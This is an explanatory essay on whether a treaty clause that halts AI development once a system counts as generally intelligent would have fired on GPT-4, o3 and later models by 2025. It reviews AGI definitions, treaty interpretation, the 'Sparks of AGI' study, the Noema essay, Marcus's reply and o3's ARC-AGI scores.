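# Would a treaty trigger based on general intelligence already have halted AI development by 2025?

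## What a generality-based halt trigger is and how to test one on past systems

A generality-based halt trigger is a treaty clause that stops or bans the development of artificial intelligence (AI) once a system counts as generally intelligent. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task. In 2023 several prominent people said that GPT-4 and other chatbots were already AGI, and in 2025 others said the same of newer systems. If they were right, a treaty with this trigger, in force since January 2023, should have halted AI development by the end of 2025. Whether it would have depends largely on how the clause was worded.

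### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 30 nations sent representatives, acknowledges this and says the term typically means a potential future AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other definitions require less. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) compares four, of which only OpenAI's requires a system to outperform humans, while the other three require rough parity.

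Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher threshold than AGI. It means an AI system that surpasses humans in most or all domains, depending on the definition. Many people now say AGI when they mean ASI, as Musser described in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely produce coherent text.

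"General-purpose AI", unlike AGI, means any AI that can do a variety of tasks. Several systems had met the *International AI Safety Report*'s criteria for it by January 2025. A treaty that banned "general-purpose AI" when its drafters meant AGI would therefore have outlawed products already on sale.

The systems in dispute are frontier language models, the most capable models of their day that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, also learn to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They use more computation for each question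 and solve harder ones, though they can also produce long chains of steps that lead nowhere. In 2025, two such systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

No treaty with a generality-based halt trigger is in force. States have not agreed on binding rules even for autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject. A United Nations conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of talks but no commitment to such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents did agree that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their talks included the point. Only proposals exist. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill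 to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a United States bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, though a national law would bind only one country. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still urging governments to act in September 2026.

### The six elements of a trigger

A trigger must specify six things before a government can apply it. The table gives an invented clause for each, and together the clauses would make a short treaty article.

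| Element | Invented clause |
|---|---|
| The system it covers | "This Article covers any AI system, including the tools that its developer supplies with it." |
| The property it names | "The relevant property is the ability to perform intellectual tasks in unrelated fields." |
| The bar | "The system must match a well-educated adult in each field." |
| The admissible evidence | "The Panel shall consider only test results that an independent laboratory has reproduced." |
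| The body that decides | "A Panel of fifteen experts shall decide by a two-thirds majority." |
| The consequence | "Within thirty days of a positive finding, all Parties shall stop the training of more capable systems." |

The word "system" matters because a system can include more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers also write "scaffolding", software around a model that lets it plan and act. A model that fails a test on its own may pass with a search engine and a calculator attached. The invented clause counts such tools as part of the system, but if it covered only "models", a developer could argue that the tools don't count.

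Most proposed agreements limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rather than generality. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Compute limits are practical because inspectors can detect and count computing hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, uses such a limit. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, combined a compute limit and a ban on AGI in one draft. However, training compute is only a proxy for ability, and it is becoming a weaker one because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly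 from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A clause about generality would apply to the ability itself, but no instrument measures that ability directly.

Definitions of AGI differ most in the level of performance they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, includes one definition that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and another that requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which is at the level of an average human, from partial AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI, which can do without help roughly everything an expert can.

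A bar also needs a rule for uneven performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Under the invented clause, which says "in each field", a single weak field keeps a system below the bar. If the clause required an average instead, strong mathematics could make up for a poor memory. The choice between these two rules may well decide more cases than the choice between an average adult and an educated one.

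It is hard to specify what evidence should set off a trigger. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers regard AI model testing as an immature science, in which rewording a question can significantly change a model's score. Pre-release test results also seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A trigger based on test scores alone will therefore tend to fire earlier than one that requires evidence from real work.

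Someone then has to formally determine whether a system meets the condition. Scholefield and colleagues would give the power to pause development to an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. If a treaty names no one to decide, each government decides for itself, and a government whose companies lead the field has an obvious motive to find that no system is close to meeting the condition.

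The consequence can range from extra audits to a complete stop, and its severity affects every earlier step. Experts who know that a positive finding will shut down an industry are likely to want more proof than experts whose finding only starts a review. Treaty conditions can also relax rules instead of tightening them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a hypothetical agreement with a cap on training compute that rises once a stated condition is met. As with a halt trigger, someone has to establish that the condition holds.

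### The retroactive test

The retroactive test applies a fixed wording to a past system and uses only the evidence available at that date. It assumes that every wording had been in force since 1 January 2023. This is a fiction, since some of the drafts date from later, but it confronts every wording with the same systems. It also removes a legal obstacle. Article 28 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs how treaties work, provides that a treaty does not normally bind a state in relation to acts or facts that predate its entry into force. All four systems in the test appeared after the assumed date:

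- GPT-4, from OpenAI (March 2023)
- o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI (April 2025)
- GPT-5, from OpenAI (August 2025)
- Claude Opus 4.5, from the rival company Anthropic (November 2025)

The cut-off is 31 December 2025. The test excludes later claims, including OpenAI's statement, which Musser discusses, that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra in September 2026. Evidence counts from the day it became public. For example, a GPT-4 score first published in late 2025 could support a finding then, but not one in March 2023.

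The test also treats each system separately, as if no earlier one had started the halt. If the trigger had fired on GPT-4, work on o3 would have been illegal, and there might have been no later systems to test.

Three verdicts are possible. A wording "fires" on a system if evidence available at the time shows that the system met the condition. It "does not fire" if the system fell short or if the wording required a result that nobody had yet produced. It "cannot be decided from the text" if the answer depends on something the drafters left open, such as how many tasks make a "wide range". Strictly speaking, a trigger fires only when the body entitled to decide declares the condition met. The verdicts assume that this body applies the wording faithfully and without delay, which favors the treaty.

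### Why one clause can yield two verdicts

Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012) observe in their commentary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, that no legal text is free of doubt about its scope, so anyone who applies a treaty has to interpret it first. Under the general rule in Article 31 of the Convention, an interpreter must read the treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement. A term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one.

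Article 32 adds supplementary means of interpretation, mainly the record of the negotiations and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use them to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable". The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, regards both articles as customary law, so they also apply to states that never joined the Convention.

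A literal reading applies the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words and disregards what the drafters were trying to prevent, while a purposive reading applies the words in light of the treaty's context and purpose. A court could not simply choose one, because the Commission describes interpretation as a "single combined operation" and gives no means of interpretation priority over the others. The two readings are better seen as the ends of a range, and as the positions that opposing governments would probably take. A verdict that both readings support is fairly secure.

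Suppose a treaty clause bans any system with "human-level ability in a wide range of intellectual tasks". A chatbot passes law and medical exams and writes decent code, but it cannot run a small project for a week without help. The trigger fires on a literal reading, because the chatbot performs many intellectual tasks at a human level. But if the purpose stated in the preamble is to prevent a catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI, the trigger does not fire on a purposive reading, because a chatbot this limited poses little threat of that.

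A treaty's purpose can also favour an early halt. If the preamble stated that nobody should build such systems until someone had shown how to control them, an interpreter could resolve every doubt about the chatbot in favour of stopping. A government that wanted to carry on would probably argue under Article 32 that shutting down a whole field of research over a chatbot is absurd. Its opponents could answer that the parties had agreed to do so.

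A state would almost certainly argue that a halt trigger should be read narrowly because the halt restricts what it may do at home. That reason alone would not be enough under the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). The case concerned an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica free navigation on a river belonging to Nicaragua "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua asked for a narrow reading because the clause limited its sovereignty, but the Court held that such clauses are read like any others.

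Nicaragua also argued that "commerce" had meant only trade in goods in 1858 and should keep that meaning, but the Court rejected this too. It presumes that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, they knew its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty has a very long or continuing duration. "Artificial general intelligence" in a permanent treaty looks like such a term. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, whereas many people now use the term for something superhuman. An evolving meaning could therefore have raised the trigger's threshold between 2023 and 2025 while the systems improved. Supporters of a halt could reply that the parties to a safety treaty cannot have meant to let changes in usage weaken it, and evidence of what the parties intended overrides the presumption. Drafters can avoid part of the problem by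 defining AGI in the treaty, but the dispute would then be about the wording of the definition, and the meaning of "human-level" is not obviously more stable.

### "This system is AGI" and "this system is dangerous"

Whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do and how widely, but the harm it might cause also depends on who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Miotti's 2023 draft defines AGI as dangerous by listing it among "dangerous artificial intelligence systems". By contrast, Baum and Villasenor argue that regulating AGI merely because it is highly capable would be a mistake, and that governments should wait until specific systems exist, study how people might misuse them, and legislate where existing law leaves a gap.

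Even tests designed to detect danger do not establish it on their own. Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would look for more persuasive evidence, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with its help. Miotti and Wasil, cited in the same review, would put the burden on developers to supply evidence of safety.

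If that burden is right, a generality trigger has a clear rationale as a precaution. It would stop development when nobody can yet show that the next system is safe, without requiring proof that the present one is harmful. The retroactive test therefore shows only whether a past system met the trigger's condition. If a wording fires on GPT-4, that doesn't establish whether GPT-4 could have caused a catastrophe. A system that stays below the bar may still be dangerous in one narrow field, such as cyber-attack.

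## The 2023 claims: the "Sparks of AGI" study and the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig

Two 2023 publications argued that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived. In March, fourteen Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper in which they called GPT-4 an incomplete AGI. A lawsuit later relied on the paper. In October, Noema magazine published "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University. They wrote about a generation of chatbots rather than a single model, and they expected people to recognize those chatbots, decades later, as the first true AGI.

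### How the Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4

Microsoft's researchers first saw GPT-4 in September 2022, about six months before the public did, according to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio episode that interviewed several of them. A small group then got access on condition of secrecy and met every Friday to compare results. They had an early version of the model that nobody had yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, which reprints a New York Times report of May 2023.

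The paper originally took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 experts signed in 1994. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper on defining machine intelligence, quotes the same definition as a fairly mainstream view. However, the statement was written to defend *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genetics. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, Bender and Hanna (2025) say that they told the lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, about this history, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. They think the paper has no well-sourced account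 of what general intelligence consists of.

The paper also defines AGI. In the wording that Baum and Villasenor quote, an AGI system has broad capabilities of intelligence at or above the human level, including reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience.

Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said his team looked for an alternative because the benchmarks might have been in GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Google's researchers had hidden a code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, to detect this problem, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also considered the existing benchmarks too easy for the model.

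Tests for humans have a different problem, which is that they don't check for abilities every human candidate has. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it scored higher than every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned that it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. GPT-4 would not remember one day's work the next, and an interviewer doesn't check for this.

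The team therefore made up tasks that it thought nobody had written down before, and judged the answers itself. Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that "Sparks of AGI" acknowledges in its introduction that this approach is subjective and informal and may not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. One good answer to a made-up task can show that a model is capable of something it did not memorize, but not how often it would succeed. Ece Kamar, one of the Microsoft researchers, told the newspaper that the behaviours were not always consistent.

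### Three experiments and what GPT-4 got wrong

In one experiment the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. The older ChatGPT had suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, laid the laptop on the eggs, and finished with the bottle and the nail. Both models had learned mainly by predicting the next word, so the researchers were surprised that GPT-4 could produce a workable arrangement of objects it had never seen.

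Bubeck found the second experiment more convincing. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical documents. The picture was crude, with an oval for a body and rectangles for legs, but it had a mane, hooves and a horn. Kamar suspected that the model had memorized a unicorn. The team then deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a new session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the edited code. GPT-4 put it on the head. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because even if a TikZ unicorn existed online, the model could hardly have memorized this altered one.

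The third experiment tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In the story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and then leaves too. When asked what everyone would think when the two men returned, GPT-4 answered that John would expect the cat to be in the basket and Mark would expect it to be in the box. It added that the box and the basket would think nothing, since they are not sentient. The answer is correct, but the question is a version of a famous one, so it is weaker evidence than the unicorn experiment that GPT-4 can handle new problems.

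The researchers also tested GPT-4 on many other subjects. They had it write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a program that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes, and a letter in Gandhi's voice that supports an electron's candidacy for president. This variety matters to the argument because even a system that drew very well would be narrow if it could do nothing else.

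GPT-4 also planned poorly, one of the failures that the researchers documented or described in interviews. Bubeck's favourite example was to give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and ask which single digit to change to alter the result in a specified way. To raise this total from 588 to 591, for example, one has to change the first 7 to an 8, which means trying several digits before answering. GPT-4 tended to name a digit at random. Its mistake then became part of the text from which it predicted the next words, and it made further errors to justify the first.

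GPT-4's arithmetic was unreliable for a related reason. It could solve some Olympiad-level problems but could also make elementary mistakes when adding two numbers. It did somewhat better when asked to write out every step, but it often skipped one. It also produced confident falsehoods, such as the wrong location for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport, and played tic-tac-toe badly.

The model had no memory between sessions. If a user explained a new software tool, the model could use it at once, but the user had to explain the tool again in the next session. The developer had to retrain the model to teach it anything permanently.

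Bubeck thought that next-word prediction might be enough to produce intelligence during training but was too limiting when a model has to plan an answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) also traces many of language models' weaknesses to being trained to predict the next word. It adds that this training makes their successes more impressive, arguing that it is remarkable for a statistical predictor of words to decode a simple letter-shifting cipher at all, even imperfectly.

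### What the study concluded

Baum and Villasenor quote the two central conclusions of "Sparks of AGI": that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level", and that the model "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The paper did not claim that GPT-4 fully met its own definition of AGI, which requires abilities at or above the human level and includes learning from experience.

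In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck distinguished "lowercase" from "uppercase" AGI. He considered GPT-4 a general intelligence in the lowercase sense because it could reason about any topic a user brought up, use tools and interact with people. He thought it would qualify as uppercase AGI if it also had memory and could learn new concepts. He did not require a body. He also did not require a general intelligence to cope with every environment or act optimally, since humans do neither.

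His colleagues did not all draw the same conclusion. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, was sceptical at first but came to think GPT-4 matched an above-average human in very many things. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, still would not say that it truly understood anything.

### Objections to the study

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same model. They could put the same questions to the public version of GPT-4, but Microsoft said it was less powerful than the version its researchers had tested. If the public version failed at a task, Microsoft's researchers could attribute the failure to changes made after their tests. *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (2023), an early study by outside researchers, found that the public version's answers varied between runs even with the randomness setting at zero, so even this version was hard to test exactly.

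A second objection concerns the training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote the day after the paper appeared that nobody could seriously test its core claim without access to that data. The worry was reasonable. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that it had mixed practice material from two mathematics benchmarks into GPT-4's training. It advised readers to take this into account when interpreting the score on one of them, though it had checked that the test questions of that benchmark were not in the training data. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) calls it virtually impossible to verify what a closed model has seen, and considers this a major problem for any commentary on such a model's "intelligence".

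Bubeck's team had anticipated this objection and made up tasks to address it. Those tasks, the best of which is the unicorn without a horn, are good evidence against the charge that GPT-4 memorized whole solutions. They are less convincing evidence that the model had seen nothing similar, because the team could search the internet but could not inspect the training data. The outside researchers who studied neural architecture search couldn't rule out overlap with the training data either, though they noted that earlier studies had often found only a limited effect on scores.

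A made-up task also loses its value as a test once it becomes known. Marcus reported a warning from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, later models might have seen the egg puzzle many times. A treaty body using such tasks would have to keep them secret and write new ones for every model.

Critics also questioned the motives behind the study. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Sap called the paper an example of companies using the research-paper format for "PR pitches". Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had chosen the word "sparks" to capture the imagination of other researchers, which does little to rebut Sap's criticism. In their favour, Lee and Eldan had both expected GPT-4 to disappoint, and Lee had worried that Microsoft was putting too much money into the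 technology. A financial interest doesn't make the results false, but it matters more than usual here because nobody without such an interest could check them on the same version of GPT-4.

Marcus also called the conclusion itself silly, because "early (yet still incomplete)" could describe almost anything, and asked whether a calculator would count. He is right that the phrase sets no limit on how much of AGI can be missing before the label no longer applies. But the comparison is unfair to the experiments, since a calculator cannot work out how to stack eggs or draw a unicorn.

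Other sceptics doubted that a system that gives good answers has the abilities a human would use to give them. Baum and Villasenor quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that people who evaluate systems like ChatGPT often "mistake performance for competence". Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that it was unclear whether GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. This objection would matter much more for a treaty trigger that required understanding than for one that required only performance.

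### The essay in Noema

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, did not run experiments. They argued from what ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude could already do, and claimed that these models were general in five respects:

- **Topics:** they can discuss anything that people have written about online.
- **Tasks:** they answer questions, summarize, translate, explain, write stories and call on other software to take actions.
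- **Modalities:** the most popular ones handle text and images, and some systems also process sound and video or connect to robots.
- **Languages:** they converse in dozens of languages and can translate between pairs for which the training data contained no examples.
- **Instructability:** they can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without retraining.

The essay's argument rests mainly on instructability. A narrow system does only what its engineers trained it to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider even a system trained on many tasks narrow, because its engineers chose all of them. A model that accepts instructions can attempt any task someone can describe. The essay's boldest claim is that such models perform "competently" at nearly every information task that humans can do, that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that has a measurable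 result.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to the 1945 computer ENIAC. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but users could program it for general purposes, which they could not do with earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. People now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In the same way, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue, a model can be an AGI and still invent court cases or make simple arithmetic mistakes. They say a model without flaws would be a superintelligence, which they regard as a separate project.

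The comparison shows how a first example can be both genuine and poor, but it doesn't establish that chatbots are such an example of general intelligence. An engineer can check whether a machine is a general-purpose computer by testing whether it follows sequential, looping and conditional instructions, but no similar list of criteria exists for general intelligence.

Why, then, did so many people refuse to call these models AGI? The authors offer four explanations:

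- **Doubts about metrics.** They largely share these. Developers often tune a model to the kind of question on a law or medical exam, so a pass means less than it does for a human, and the models of 2023 were not fully qualified lawyers or doctors. People also tend to mistake fluent writing for intelligence.
- **Commitment to rival theories.** Some researchers, including Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky, believe that intelligence requires explicit symbols and rules. The authors reply that a good test should be enough, whatever is inside the machine, and that anyone who finds the test inadequate should improve it.
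- **Belief that humans are special.** Some people may accept no evidence at all, or may insist that an AGI must be conscious. The authors would keep consciousness out of the definition, since nobody can measure it and it would not change how well a system performs.
- **Economic fear.** People who expect AGI to harm workers may prefer to deny that it exists. The authors would rather discuss openly who gains and who loses.

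The last three reasons are partly about critics' motives, and a critic with a bad motive can still be right. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argue, against the rival theories, that a neural network can in principle learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute. That is a good reply to anyone who says that neural networks can never be intelligent, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT could do in October 2023. They also appeal to better tests, but by their own account researchers were still developing those tests.

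Despite their essay's title, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe general intelligence as "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". They see a real break between narrow and general systems, but only gradual improvement within general intelligence. They cite research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who found that some sudden jumps in ability come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right only about 35% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 99%, that figure rises to about 90%. A test that gives no partial credit would therefore show a much larger gain than one that scores each digit.

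This is awkward for a halt trigger, which must be either met or not met. Someone would have to choose which parts of the scorecard count and what score each one requires, and the essay does not do so. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make a related criticism of the claim that the models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. The claim implies that whatever the models did badly, such as arithmetic and sticking to facts, is less important than translation or writing code. The essay never explains why, and other researchers consider logic and arithmetic essential.

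### Marcus's reply

Marcus and Davis responded within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) argues that the essay lowered the standard for AGI. He had drawn up criteria for AGI the year before, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term. His definition, which Baum and Villasenor quote, requires flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a human's. He and Davis argue that the chatbots fell short of this definition mainly on reliability. The chatbots could not count, multiply five-digit numbers, work out family relationships reliably or keep to the rules of chess, and they made things up in biographies. According to Marcus, Legg agreed that the essay had lowered the standard.

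Some of these examples damage the essay more than others. Multiplication meets all three of the essay's conditions, so a failure at it counts against the claim about nearly every information task. The failures are also little disputed, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge simple arithmetic mistakes and Bubeck had reported the same of GPT-4. Counting, family relationships and the rules of chess also meet the conditions. The claim allows for exceptions, but these are basic abilities, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not specify how many exceptions they would accept.

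Other examples from Marcus and Davis do not count against the essay's claim. One is driving, which is not a task that anyone poses and answers in words. Another is cross-examining a hostile witness, for which it would be hard to define a measurable result. Marcus and Davis also say that chatbots cannot summarize or answer questions "competently", but they offer no measurements, and neither do Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who say the opposite. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appear to call a system competent if it can usually do the task, while Marcus and Davis appear to require that it be dependable.

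Marcus and Davis also argue that being useful for many purposes is not the same as being intelligent. Graphics chips were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training AI, and the World Wide Web was built to share scientific papers and now supports online shopping, but nobody calls either one AGI. This objection counts against an argument based only on the number of uses. It is weaker against an argument based on instructability, because a person has to find each new use for a graphics chip and write the software for it, whereas a chatbot can attempt a new task from a plain description.

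The reply's argument about "the most important parts" is stronger. Nobody can know which parts of AGI matter most before someone has built it. Marcus and Davis suspect that planning and a lasting model of the world, both weak in the chatbots of 2023, will prove essential. The same ignorance weakens their own forecast that AGI was probably still a few paradigm shifts away, although they state it more cautiously.

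Their last argument is that if language models were AGI, "presumably everybody would use them, for everything", yet engineers in robotics, planning and game playing mostly used other methods. This doesn't follow, because a system can be general and still be worse than specialized systems at many jobs. Humans are generally intelligent, for example, but engineers prefer a calculator to a human for long division.

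The reply therefore seriously weakens the claim that chatbots were competent at almost everything. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they had moved from narrow to general intelligence, because Marcus and Davis reject that claim mainly by requiring that a general intelligence also be reliable.

### The claims as a trigger would need them

A treaty body would have had to turn each of these positions into a property, a bar and a body of evidence.

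| Position | Property | Bar | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Microsoft study | Broad capabilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience | At or above human level; the authors claimed "strikingly close" | Made-up tasks, which Microsoft's own researchers judged on an unreleased version |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | The ability to take on new information tasks from instructions | "Competently", with no named group of humans for comparison | A general survey of what several chatbots could do |
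| Marcus and Davis | Flexible, general intelligence that is also resourceful and reliable | Comparable to a human or better | Failures on simple tasks, mostly without measurements |

The Microsoft study is the easiest to date and to match to a system, since it concerns GPT-4 and appeared in the same month as the model. Its standard is harder to apply. A drafter would have to decide whether "close to" the human level is enough, and which human sets that level for a model that Bubeck called superhuman at coding but that still made addition errors. The drafter would also have to decide whether a system without lasting memory can count as learning from experience. If the treaty admitted only results that an independent laboratory had reproduced, the body could not have used the study's own experiments in March 2023 and would have had to run new ones on the public model.

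The essay wasn't available as evidence until October 2023, and it covers chatbots as a class. Its standard for general intelligence is easier to meet than the study's because it doesn't include planning or lasting memory. To use this standard in a treaty, a drafter would have to replace "competently" with a pass mark and decide whether a system must reach that mark on every kind of information task or only on most.

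## The claims that the reasoning models of 2025 are AGI

Most of the later claims concern reasoning models, especially OpenAI's o3. The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI on the day of its release in April 2025, and that December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had built AGIs. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence. All of them could cite better models than the writers of 2023 could, but their standards for AGI differed widely.

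### What changed between GPT-4 and o3

GPT-4 did badly on Bubeck's puzzle about the digits of a sum because it started writing its answer immediately. o3 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI explains in o3's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it trained o3 to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. o3 can also use tools while it reasons, for example to crop an image, search the web or run a calculation in Python. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025 as its first reasoning models that could combine such tools on their own (OpenAI, 2025).

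In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, an AI researcher who had recently left Google, explained why he thought o3's score mattered. In his view, earlier language models store millions of small procedures learned from human text and apply the one that fits the prompt, but they cannot combine procedures into a new one when a task is unfamiliar. He thought o3 could, by searching through many possible chains of thought, presumably with another model to rate how promising each was. This was partly guesswork, since OpenAI had not published the details. Chollet also saw a weakness in this approach, because a chain of thought is ordinary language and cannot be run like a computer program to see whether it works, and the model that rates it may be wrong on unfamiliar tasks.

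### o3's scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's evidence came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles he introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, with no language or factual knowledge, and each one is unique, so memorized answers are useless. GPT-4 scored close to zero, and its successor GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

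o3 did far better, but its scores depend heavily on the version. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried a preview in December 2024 at two levels of computation. It published results for the released model in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). All the scores below are for puzzles that it does not publish.

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
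| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | – |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | – |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | 2.9% |

ARC Prize later estimated that the preview cost about $26 a puzzle at the lower level and $4,560 at the higher one. It had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

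Whether 87.5% is human-level depends on which people the score is compared with. *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) compared it with a human benchmark of 85%, which the preview beat. But two people who tried the original private puzzles had scored 97% and 98%, and ARC Prize had no official human score for the hidden puzzles at that time.

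OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model had less computation available for each question. It could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles but did not train the released model on ARC-AGI directly. Training on practice puzzles is legitimate, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from it. On its highest setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model finished tended to be the easier ones.

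A treaty body examining the o3 released in April 2025 therefore could not have relied on the 87.5% figure. It could have examined the preview as a separate system if the treaty covered unreleased models, as the invented clause about "any AI system" would.

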